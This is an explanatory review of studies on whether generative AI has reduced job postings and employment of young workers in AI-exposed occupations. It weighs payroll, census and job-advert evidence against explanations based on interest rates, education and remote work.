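Frank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release suddenly raised public awareness of AI but not its capabilities, since the length of the tasks that leading models can complete was already doubling about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI was adding to the decline, its effect should therefore have been small in 2023 and larger in 2025, whereas the effect of a hiring correction or an interest rate rise should fade.

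The estimates that find an AI effect don't closely follow the growth in AI's abilities. The Dallas figure grew by 5 percent in the first 13 months after the release and by about 3 more in roughly the next 14. The World Bank's gap reached about 10 percent within three quarters, took five more quarters to reach 15, and then widened to about 20 percent by mid-2025. That last increase looks more like the effect of an advancing technology, but it covers only two quarters. A shock from 2022 would make postings fall quickly at first and then more slowly. However, companies can take years to adopt a new technology, so hiring needn't follow AI's abilities closely.

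The New York Fed's stable gap is ambiguous for the same reason as the last row of the invented table. If lower interest rates after September 2024 should have revived exposed postings, but those postings only stopped falling, AI may have held them down. This can't be the default reading, though, because anyone could use it to infer a hidden AI effect whether the gap fell, stayed flat or rose.

Newer data weaken the case that job postings in exposed occupations are steadily declining because of AI. Indeed's postings rebounded most in those occupations between May 2025 and May 2026, while AI became much more capable. The World Bank's data end in June 2025 and the New York Fed's end in 2025, so neither study covers most of that rebound. If the gap in the New York Fed's event study closes once it includes data through 2026, AI can at most have slowed the recovery.

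Frank and colleagues argue that a better answer requires records of which employers use AI. For example, two insurance companies in the same state face the same interest rates and tax law. If only one uses AI to process claims, the difference in their postings for claims handlers is better evidence of AI's effect than a change in postings after any particular date. Liu and Webber partly do this by comparing postings with AI adoption across firms and industries.

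## Young workers' payroll records and the interest-rate explanation

Payroll records show who has a job, whereas a job advert may never lead to a hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use these records to compare young Americans in jobs that AI could partly do with young Americans in other jobs. They have updated the study several times since August 2025. They find no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but employment among young workers in exposed occupations has fallen far behind employment among other young workers. Two economists at Google think higher interest rates are a likelier cause than AI.

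### What the payroll data cover

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American employees. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. A second sample follows firms from January 2018 to check for trends that began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by beta and divide them into fifths. Customer service representatives, accountants and software developers are in the most exposed fifth, and health aides are in the least exposed.

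Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the main sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. These figures probably overstate national job growth, because firms that survive for five years tend to grow faster than average. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

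A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counts 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs. That is the difference between actual employment and what it would have been if white-collar work had kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The gap therefore measures a slowdown from any cause, and the researchers themselves mention interest rates and pandemic over-hiring.

### How the 19 percent gap arises

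Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If each group started at 100, the exposed group is now at 89 and the other at 110, and

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

so employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

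About 57 percent of workers in this age group were in exposed jobs in November 2022, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds hardly changed (0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 = 0.98). The age group is also less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing young workers would amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), so a large gap among the young can exist without widespread job losses.

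The 19 percent may overstate how many jobs have disappeared, because some young people who couldn't get an exposed job probably took a less exposed one. Of every 100 workers in the age group in 2022, 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had others. By 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47. If 2 of the 47 were there only because they couldn't get exposed jobs, moving them back would make the numbers about 53 and 45, and the gap would be 12 percent instead of 19.

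### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment can fall because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the past year's hires and separations (workers who quit, retired or lost their jobs) as shares of employment a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoffs don't explain the employment gap between those jobs. The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged after 2022.

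This agrees with the fall in job adverts. Employers would do the same whether the cause was AI or high interest rates, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. California may be a partial exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims there that found some signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates.

Pay doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations either. Base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed jobs, although weaker demand for young workers should eventually lower it whatever the cause. Employers are slow to change salaries, and the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

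### Jobs where AI does the whole task

Any effect of AI on employment should be larger where people hand tasks over to AI than where they use it for help. Anthropic's records of Claude use separate the two, which makes this testable. Telling Claude to format a document counts as automation, while asking it to explain a concept counts as assistance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by automation, assistance and total use at the same time. An increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 30, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Assistance was not associated with slower growth, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. In newer Claude records, the difference for the youngest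 group was similar, at 8.4 points.

Interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern, so it is some of the study's best evidence for an AI effect. But the comparison doesn't control for education or interest rates. Receptionists and accountants score high on automation and chief executives score high on assistance, and these occupations differ in many other ways. The classification also depends on how people use Claude, and many of these users may not work in the occupations whose tasks they give it.

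Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19 percent, and least in the states that use it least. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between kinds of use, because states with heavy use presumably have many technology companies, which had their own reasons to cut hiring.

### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet wrote their essay in response to the first version of the Stanford study. Their employer, Google, sells AI and has an interest in people not blaming AI for lost jobs. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab but has no obvious stake in the answer. Both sides use the same exposure scores, so they agree on which jobs are exposed but disagree about causes.

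Adverts for the most exposed occupations peaked in the spring of 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. Employment follows adverts with a delay, because a company that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. Young workers' employment could therefore have fallen from November 2022 because employers began posting fewer adverts that spring.

AI came into use too slowly to explain such an early fall. By June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, almost half of the total decline in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers seen in the data then available had already happened. But in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months, according to Census Bureau data that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite.

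Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that higher interest rates would hurt exposed occupations more, because many of their workers are in industries they regard as especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. But about 62 percent of the most exposed workers are in other industries, so the interest-rate explanation would require rates to affect exposed jobs there as well.

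Their comparison with early 2020, when adverts for exposed jobs also fell more than others, is less convincing. The payroll records show that hiring in the same months fell less in exposed jobs than in others, and that fewer people left exposed jobs. The pandemic was an unusual downturn because office staff could work from home, but the mismatch between adverts and hiring makes 2020 a doubtful guide to how hiring in exposed jobs responds to a shock.

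Young workers suffer in most downturns, whether or not a new technology is spreading. Companies normally recruit experienced people from one another, which opens up lower-level jobs. When the economy slows, employed people stay in their jobs, so fewer open up for beginners. According to LinkedIn data, entry-level hiring in July 2025 was 23 percent below its pre-pandemic level, and all hiring was 18 percent below. Relative to those baselines, entry-level hiring was about 6 percent lower than overall hiring (0.77 / 0.82 = 0.94), a much smaller gap than the one in the payroll data.

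### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a hiring freeze at every level of experience can look like a loss of junior jobs. In their example, an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers hire nobody and lay off nobody. The table assumes 100 workers at each age and retirement after 65.

| Age | Before the freeze | One year later | Change |
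|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 31–65 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Total | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2% |

The 25-year-olds turn 26 and move into the next age group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Each older group also loses its oldest workers but gains as many from the group below. The youngest group therefore shrinks by a quarter, although the occupation as a whole shrinks by only 2 percent and the employer never treats beginners differently.

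The example shows that a gap among young workers isn't enough to prove that AI replaces beginners in particular. It doesn't explain why hiring would fall more in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain that difference by interest rates. They also report that adverts for junior and senior posts in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, as they would in a general cut in hiring. The New York Fed later found the same parallel fall.

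A milder version of the example fits the Stanford figures surprisingly well. Suppose that from November 2022 onward, employers in exposed occupations hired 20 percent fewer 22-year-olds than before, relative to other employers. Each year, one more of the four ages in the group (22 to 25) would be 20 percent smaller, so the gap would grow by 5 percentage points a year for four years and then stay at 20 percent.

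| Date | Gap in the example | Gap in the payroll data |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| June 2026 | 18% | 19% |

Real employers also hire people aged 23 to 25 and lose some of those workers, so the actual group should adjust faster than this. But a single lasting drop in hiring could still produce a gap that widens for years. The widening from 15 to 19 percent therefore doesn't show that the cause was getting stronger in the way we might expect AI to.

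Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent after November 2022, which is further evidence against a hiring freeze at all ages. In the example, ageing alone can at best keep employment in the older groups level. A large generation reaching its late thirties may explain some of the growth, but employers probably also kept hiring experienced people for exposed jobs.

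A general slowdown could still hurt young people in exposed jobs more. Many of those jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and depend on being hired at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked jobs that don't require a degree, and workers aged 18 to 21, where the normal need for new recruits differs less between exposed and other jobs. Both groups showed a similar gap, which suggests that employers cut hiring more for exposed jobs.

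### Do interest rates explain the gap?

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much young workers' employment changed in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026. They compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, first without controls and then among occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the difference in percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25.

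| Control | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

In the main version of this test, which uses firms followed since 2018, the estimate is −0.179 without controls and −0.178 with the interest-rate control. At face value, interest rates explain almost none of the estimate. The control uses estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues (2020) of how employment in each occupation responds to changes in monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who suggested the test to the Stanford economists, cite the same research in support of the interest-rate explanation because it found that such changes hit people with easily automated tasks harder.

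*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction workers, for example, are very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. When the economists looked separately at occupations with high and low sensitivity to rates, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse in both groups.

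The weakness of this test is its measure of sensitivity to interest rates, which is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction and manufacturing. The measure also combines workers of all ages and groups occupations more broadly than the AI scores do. It may therefore be a poor guide to whether expensive borrowing made software companies and consultancies stop recruiting graduates in 2022. If it ranks office jobs badly, controlling for it will change the estimate very little, even if interest rates caused much of the decline.

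The other main reply to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, so the effect of higher borrowing costs should then have started to fade. But as the milder hiring example shows, the gap can keep growing for a few years if hiring merely stays low. The interest-rate explanation still has to account for why hiring of young people into exposed jobs had not recovered by mid-2026, especially as Indeed's adverts for exposed occupations had rebounded over the preceding year. Most of those new adverts may have been for experienced workers, as they were in software.

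The technology slump isn't the main cause of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations changes the estimate from −19.3 to −19.0 points, and leaving out technology firms changes it to −16.6. The tax rule on software development costs is therefore also unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### The education control

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree changes the estimate far more than controlling for interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations in which similar shares of workers had degrees in 2017, the estimate shrinks by half, to −0.091, and is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than economists usually require. The estimate is −0.080 and not statistically significant when they control for interest rates, education and remote work together.

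Education could be a confounder. School and university closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, and employers may therefore have hired fewer of them across all graduate jobs, which also tend to be exposed to AI. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed likewise warn that education might explain the link they found between AI exposure and worker outcomes.

But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so employers may need fewer beginners in jobs that rely on it. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI along with the effect of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range.

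The uncertainty is wider than that range. With all three controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the result is consistent with either no AI effect or one as large as the estimate without controls.

More data of the same kind may not help much, because education and exposure overlap so closely. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones.

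Brynjolfsson and colleagues also analyzed occupations with many graduates separately from those with few. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment generally fell, and AI exposure made little difference. This suggests that something hurt young graduates whether or not AI could do much of their work. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. A decline in the quality of graduates can't explain that result. AI could, but so could older software, since the exposed jobs that need no degree include many clerical ones.

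### A decline that began in 2020

Before ChatGPT's release, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was already falling relative to that in the least exposed jobs. This relative employment rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020, during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points. It was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 points of the fall came afterwards.

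Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if exposed jobs were only losing their pandemic gains, the decline should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. This is a good argument that over-hiring isn't the whole explanation. But the decline doesn't seem to have sped up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 (13 points over 29 months) and about 0.40 from then until June 2026 (17 points over 43 months).

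These averages may hide changes of pace within each period, and AI could have started driving the decline just as the pandemic correction ended. But a single cause that began around 2020 and continued would be a simpler explanation. Remote work is one candidate, because it makes beginners harder to train, and damage to education is another. Interest rates are a weaker candidate, because they were close to zero for the first year and a half of the decline.

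### When the decline begins within firms

To remove causes that affect all of a firm's staff alike, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers at the same firm, using an event study with a separate effect for each firm in each month. The Dallas Fed's comparison within industries similarly removed causes that affect a whole industry.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported that with this method the decline becomes notable only in 2024, not in late 2022 or 2023. They accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the AI explanation much better than an earlier one, because by then companies had been able to buy business versions of ChatGPT and learn to use them. The economists put the decline at about 16 percent by October 2025, up from 13 percent with data to July.

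*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also concludes that other forces plausibly reduced the hiring of young people around 2022 and that a direct effect of AI becomes more plausible by 2024. Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow at the institute, so the brief isn't entirely independent.

The within-firm result has since weakened. For the August 2026 version, the Stanford economists improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations and filled in missing job codes. The decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5 percent under the original rules for choosing firms, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). When they include nearly all firms, the decline is about 7 percent and statistically significant.

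The second most exposed fifth now shows a fall of 11 to 12 percent, larger than that of the most exposed fifth. We would expect the reverse if AI were the cause, although beta is too rough a measure for small differences in rank to mean much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that this sensitivity "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

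The headline figure also now comes from a different method. The 13 and 16 percent in earlier versions came from the within-firm method, while the 19 percent is a simple comparison of two groups. The within-firm estimate has shrunk, so the three numbers do not show a gap growing steadily by one measure.

### A smaller gap in the national survey

ADP's clients aren't a random sample of American employers, since they are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. The Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey covers the whole country, but only through 2024 so far. It shows that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. In the ADP data, the difference over the same period was 13.2 points.

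The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did 7 points worse in the ADP data but 25 points better in the survey.

Most of the disagreement between ADP and the survey comes from education, health and public administration. Weighting the sector figures by each sector's share of young workers nationally reduces the ADP gap only from about 13 points to 11, which suggests that ADP's mix of industries isn't the main problem. Also replacing ADP's figure for education, health and public administration with the survey's reduces the gap to about 3 points, close to the survey's result. ADP's clients probably underrepresent hospitals, schools and government offices.

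Part of the survey's result may be an artefact of how responses are weighted. The Census Bureau changed its immigration estimates for 2024, which changed the weight it gives each respondent. Weights fell most for young people who live in someone else's household, such as their parents', and these people are more common in the least exposed jobs. Employment in those jobs therefore appears to grow more slowly, which narrows the gap. Without weights, the gap is 4.7 points, still barely a third of ADP's.

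The monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, too few to be useful here. For now, the ADP figure is reasonable evidence about young people in white-collar industries, but weak evidence of the size of the gap nationwide.

### Government records of hiring

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that employers file with the government, which cover far more firms than ADP's data. It studies workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of these workers fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, adjusted for other factors. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

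Fewer hires were the main cause, as in the ADP data. The hiring rate largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the size of the workforce, which had shrunk. Suppose an industry employs 400 young people and hires 100 a year, a rate of 25 percent. If hires fall to 80, the rate drops to 20 percent. Once employment has shrunk to 320, the same 80 hires are again 25 percent, even though employment has not recovered.

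Tucker also provides the best test of the interest-rate explanation, because the test doesn't depend on the measure by Zens and colleagues. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, which contradicts what Iscenko and Curto Millet assume about information and finance. At most a quarter of young workers' relative decline up to mid-2025 may be due to such changes. If that share applies to the 12 percent fall, interest rates account for no more than about 3 percentage points of it. This estimate is based on how industries reacted on average, so the unusually steep rate rises of 2022 may have had a larger effect.

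The timing is harder to reconcile with AI. In Tucker's comparison, hiring of young people dropped relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few companies could have replaced recruits with a chatbot within weeks. In the Stanford comparison within firms, the drop began in 2024. Because Tucker compares industries rather than the firms within them, sudden hiring cuts at large technology and finance companies in the winter of 2022–23 could look like an immediate effect of AI. Some trends in these records also shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker discusses remote work and rising education as possible reasons.

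### Unemployment among recent graduates

If young people could no longer find work in exposed occupations or anywhere else, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen faster than among other groups. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were searching for jobs and AI was in wider use than in any earlier summer. They found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly that summer either.

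SIEPR reports that graduates' unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But unemployment has risen in general, by 0.77 points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

These results don't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the shortfall of young workers in exposed ones. Unemployment figures can therefore fail to show a change in which jobs young people get. That change may reduce graduates' pay and training even if nearly all of them find work.

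## Job adverts in Britain, hiring in France and Canada, and remote work

Most jobs that a chatbot can help with can also be done from home. Remote work spread in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and may have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Remote work could explain much of what economists have attributed to AI. Official counts of British job adverts show how difficult it is to separate the effects of the two.

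### Nine language models rate British jobs

Many studies of AI and jobs, including the Stanford payroll study, rely on exposure ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues examined how much the choice of model matters by having nine models rate the same work: five from OpenAI, three from Google, and GLM 5.2.

Each model rated 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or carrying heavy objects, in each of 25 groups of occupations. It estimated how likely generative AI was to save a typical worker at least a quarter of the time an activity takes. Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold at half. The researchers then weighted the activities by how important British workers said they were in their own jobs.

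The models ranked jobs by exposure in a similar order, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings. But the share of British jobs scored as highly exposed (above 0.5) ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. Henseke and colleagues therefore used only each occupation's place in the ranking. Using only one company's models would not have avoided the problem, because successive versions of Google's model differed from one another as much as models from different companies did.

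Averaging the nine rankings reduces errors specific to one model, but not errors the models share, and all nine models may have been trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens. The averaged ranking does predict who uses AI. In the first half of 2024, about 47 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs reported using AI software at work, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed fifth.

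### The fall in exposed adverts

Britain's Office for National Statistics counts online job adverts by occupation and local authority district. Henseke and colleagues added up these counts for each quarter from 2017 and ran an event study with the third quarter of 2022 as the base, as the New York Fed did. They controlled for each occupation's usual number of adverts in each district, and for changes over time in each region and each broad class of occupation. They were therefore comparing similar occupations, such as lawyers with architects rather than with cleaners.

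Job adverts for occupations more exposed to AI fell clearly relative to those for less exposed ones, whichever of the nine models' ratings was used. For two occupations 50 points apart on a 100-point exposure ranking, new adverts for the more exposed one were about 14 percent lower, relative to the other, between the start of 2023 and mid-2025 than in the base quarter. The number of adverts online at any one time was about 16 percent lower by the same comparison.

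Extending the period to mid-2026 shrinks the average fall in new adverts to 12 percent. If every quarter counts equally, the gap in the last four quarters must have been only about 8 percent. Adverts for exposed jobs in Britain thus seem to have partly recovered, as they did in the United States.

The British data also show a large relative fall in new adverts for the more exposed occupation before ChatGPT's release. In 2017–19 the ratio of its new adverts to the other occupation's was 27 to 36 percent higher than in the base quarter, but by the third quarter of 2020 that difference had disappeared. This fall of 21 to 27 percent was larger than the one after ChatGPT's release, and it coincided with the pandemic and the move to working from home.

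### Why remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate

Henseke and colleagues measured an occupation's suitability for remote work by the share of its full-time staff who mainly worked from home between July 2021 and June 2022. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with AI exposure. A hypothetical set of occupations shows why that correlation is a problem.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Can be done from home | Change in adverts |
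|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | High | Yes | −30% |
| Accountant | High | Yes | −30% |
| Copywriter | High | Yes | −30% |
| Nurse | Low | No | −10% |
| Bricklayer | Low | No | −10% |
| Receptionist | High | No | −20% |

Excluding receptionists, adverts for the three exposed occupations fell by 20 points more than adverts for nurses and bricklayers. AI, remote work, or any combination of the two could account for that difference. Each explanation fits the five occupations perfectly, so collecting millions more adverts for the same occupations wouldn't show which is correct.

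Only the receptionists make it possible to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, because their work is exposed to AI but has to be done at a front desk. Their adverts fell by 10 points more than the nurses' did, so the calculation attributes 10 points to AI and the other 10 to remote work. But this split depends on a single occupation. If hotels and clinics cut receptionists because they had installed check-in screens, the calculation would wrongly attribute those cuts to AI. If another language model rated receptionists as having low exposure, no occupation would be left to separate the two effects.

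The real data are less extreme. A correlation of 0.82 means that remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure between occupations (0.82² = 0.67), and the remaining third can be used to separate the two. But when Henseke and colleagues allowed adverts for remote-friendly occupations to follow their own path over time, the fall in exposed adverts disappeared. The table shows the results for new adverts up to mid-2026, again for a difference of 50 points in exposure. The baseline is the third quarter of 2022 in the first column of results and all of 2022 in the second.

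| Model that rated the jobs | Without the remote-work control | With the remote-work control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −16% | −1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −16% | −1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −13% | +11% |
| GPT-5.5 | −9% | +18% |
| Average of all nine | −12% | +10% |

The estimated effect of AI exposure on job adverts depends on the model used, with an increase of almost a fifth using GPT-5.5 and no effect using GPT-4o. Seven of the nine models gave a statistically significant increase. The average increase is 10 percent, but it is not significant after accounting for disagreement between models, which makes up 98 percent of the measured uncertainty.

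Even the seven significant results are less certain than they look, because the margins of error for each model are probably too narrow. The analysis has more than 1.2 million combinations of occupation, district and quarter, but each occupation has the same exposure score in every district. If companies across Britain stop hiring programmers, adverts fall in Leeds and Bristol together, and the calculation counts these as separate pieces of evidence.

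The increase doesn't prove that AI created jobs, either. With the remote-work control, adverts for exposed occupations were already relatively higher before the pandemic under eight of the nine models, so the adjusted figures also have a pre-trend. British adverts for exposed jobs fell, but these data can't show how much of the fall was due to AI.

### Comparing British firms and the jobs inside them

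*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) found more signs of an AI effect in Britain. In its difference-in-differences analysis of 2021 to 2025, firms whose staff do work more exposed to AI reduced employment relative to other firms, and the cuts were concentrated in junior positions. Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the research compares occupations as well as firms.

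These two comparisons control for different shocks. Comparing firms controls for shocks that affect all employers equally, such as a national slowdown, but not for those that hit firms with staff more exposed to AI harder. For example, a consultancy that relies on clients' investment budgets may suffer more from high interest rates than a care home does, whether or not the consultancy uses AI.

Comparing jobs within the same firm, as the Stanford comparison does, also removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone at an employer, such as a bad year or higher borrowing costs.

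Comparing jobs within a firm doesn't remove shocks that affect only some of those jobs. For example, a bank may have hired too many analysts in 2021, and its analysts, unlike its branch cashiers, can work from home. The link between AI exposure and remote work is no weaker within a firm, because the jobs people can do remotely are mostly the ones a chatbot can help with.

Starting in 2021 also leaves out earlier trends. In the official counts, most of the pre-ChatGPT decline in adverts for exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones, happened between 2019 and autumn 2020. A study that starts in 2021 could therefore show the two groups moving together until ChatGPT's release and pass the usual test for pre-trends, even though the longer series fails it.

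According to a summary of Klein Teeselink's work, AI has had effects in highly paid segments and may reduce wage inequality. Henseke and colleagues also found, in all nine of their models, that the pay advantage of exposed occupations has shrunk since 2022, by about 2 percent for a 50-point difference in exposure. But the advantage had already shrunk by nearly 3 percent between 2017–19 and 2022. It was flat from 2021 to 2023 and started falling again in 2024, which fits the gradual spread of AI better than the release date of ChatGPT.

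### Remote work and the hiring of beginners

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) make the strongest case that remote work caused the fall in junior hiring. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from several countries. For each occupation, they tracked the share of new hires who were junior and the share of postings that asked for limited experience.

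Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work predict the same declines. By either measure, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in an occupation one standard deviation above average than in one a standard deviation below. The share of postings open to people with limited experience had fallen by about 3 points more. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures in one calculation, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

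A comparison of this kind tends to favour whichever cause the researchers measure more accurately. If an AI score is partly noise, some of AI's effect will be attributed to remote work, because suitability for remote work is a cleaner measure of which jobs are office jobs. AI scores are noisy, as the nine models' disagreements show. Lambert and Schindler got similar results with other exposure measures, and they also replaced suitability for remote work with how much people actually worked from home. They had no equally good record of how much each employer used AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on AI adoption.

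Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article on the paper, reports that the junior share of hires began to fall in four countries in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the fall, but the timing doesn't show that remote work did. People had been working from home since 2020, two years before the fall began, while interest rates started rising at almost the same time as the fall. The hiring boom of 2021 may have hidden remote work's effect on junior hiring until then, because employers short of staff took beginners anyway.

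The newsletter also suggests that remote work may have made junior jobs easier for AI to take over. When offices emptied, companies split these jobs into separate written tasks that people could hand over online, and a language model can do tasks in that form. If this is right, controlling for remote work would remove part of AI's effect, much as controlling for education might in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler's result would then correctly describe which jobs lost beginners but understate AI's effect.

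Two other American studies point to remote work as a cause. Liberty Street Economics estimates that it explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They found that differences between younger and older workers remained when they compared occupations with equal AI exposure. The later period includes 2022 and 2023, when few companies had put AI to serious use, so the estimate is weak evidence about 2025 or 2026.

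The other study, by the economist Joshua Mask, looks at pay. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work than in others, while AI exposure has no consistent negative effect. Lower pay in remote jobs could mean that employers value beginners less there, or that some people accept less money to work at home. In the second case, it would not indicate weak demand.

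### Why the payroll records disagree

In the American payroll data, by contrast, controlling for remote work reduced the gap in young workers' employment only slightly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) therefore lists remote work among the explanations that do not seem sufficient, although it says the cause is still unsettled.

Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler study the junior share of hires, while the Stanford economists count young people in work. In this invented occupation, employers normally hire 100 people a year, 30 of them beginners:

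| Year | All hires | Beginners hired | Beginners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| AI reduces hiring at every level by a fifth | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Remote work lets employers recruit 20 more experienced people | 120 | 30 | 25% |

In the second row, beginners have six fewer jobs because of AI, but their share doesn't change, so Lambert and Schindler's measure would show no effect. In the third row, their share falls by 5 points although employers hired as many beginners as before, so a count of young workers would show no change.

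The definitions of a junior worker differ too. In the Stanford study, the junior group is everyone aged 22 to 25. That includes a 25-year-old programmer with four years' experience but leaves out a 40-year-old nurse who retrains and takes a first job in programming, even though an employer would regard the nurse as a beginner. Labels in job adverts are also inconsistent. The job site ZipRecruiter classed 38.6 percent of its postings as entry-level in March 2026, down from 43.4 percent three years earlier, while LinkUp's share for 2025 was only about a third as large.

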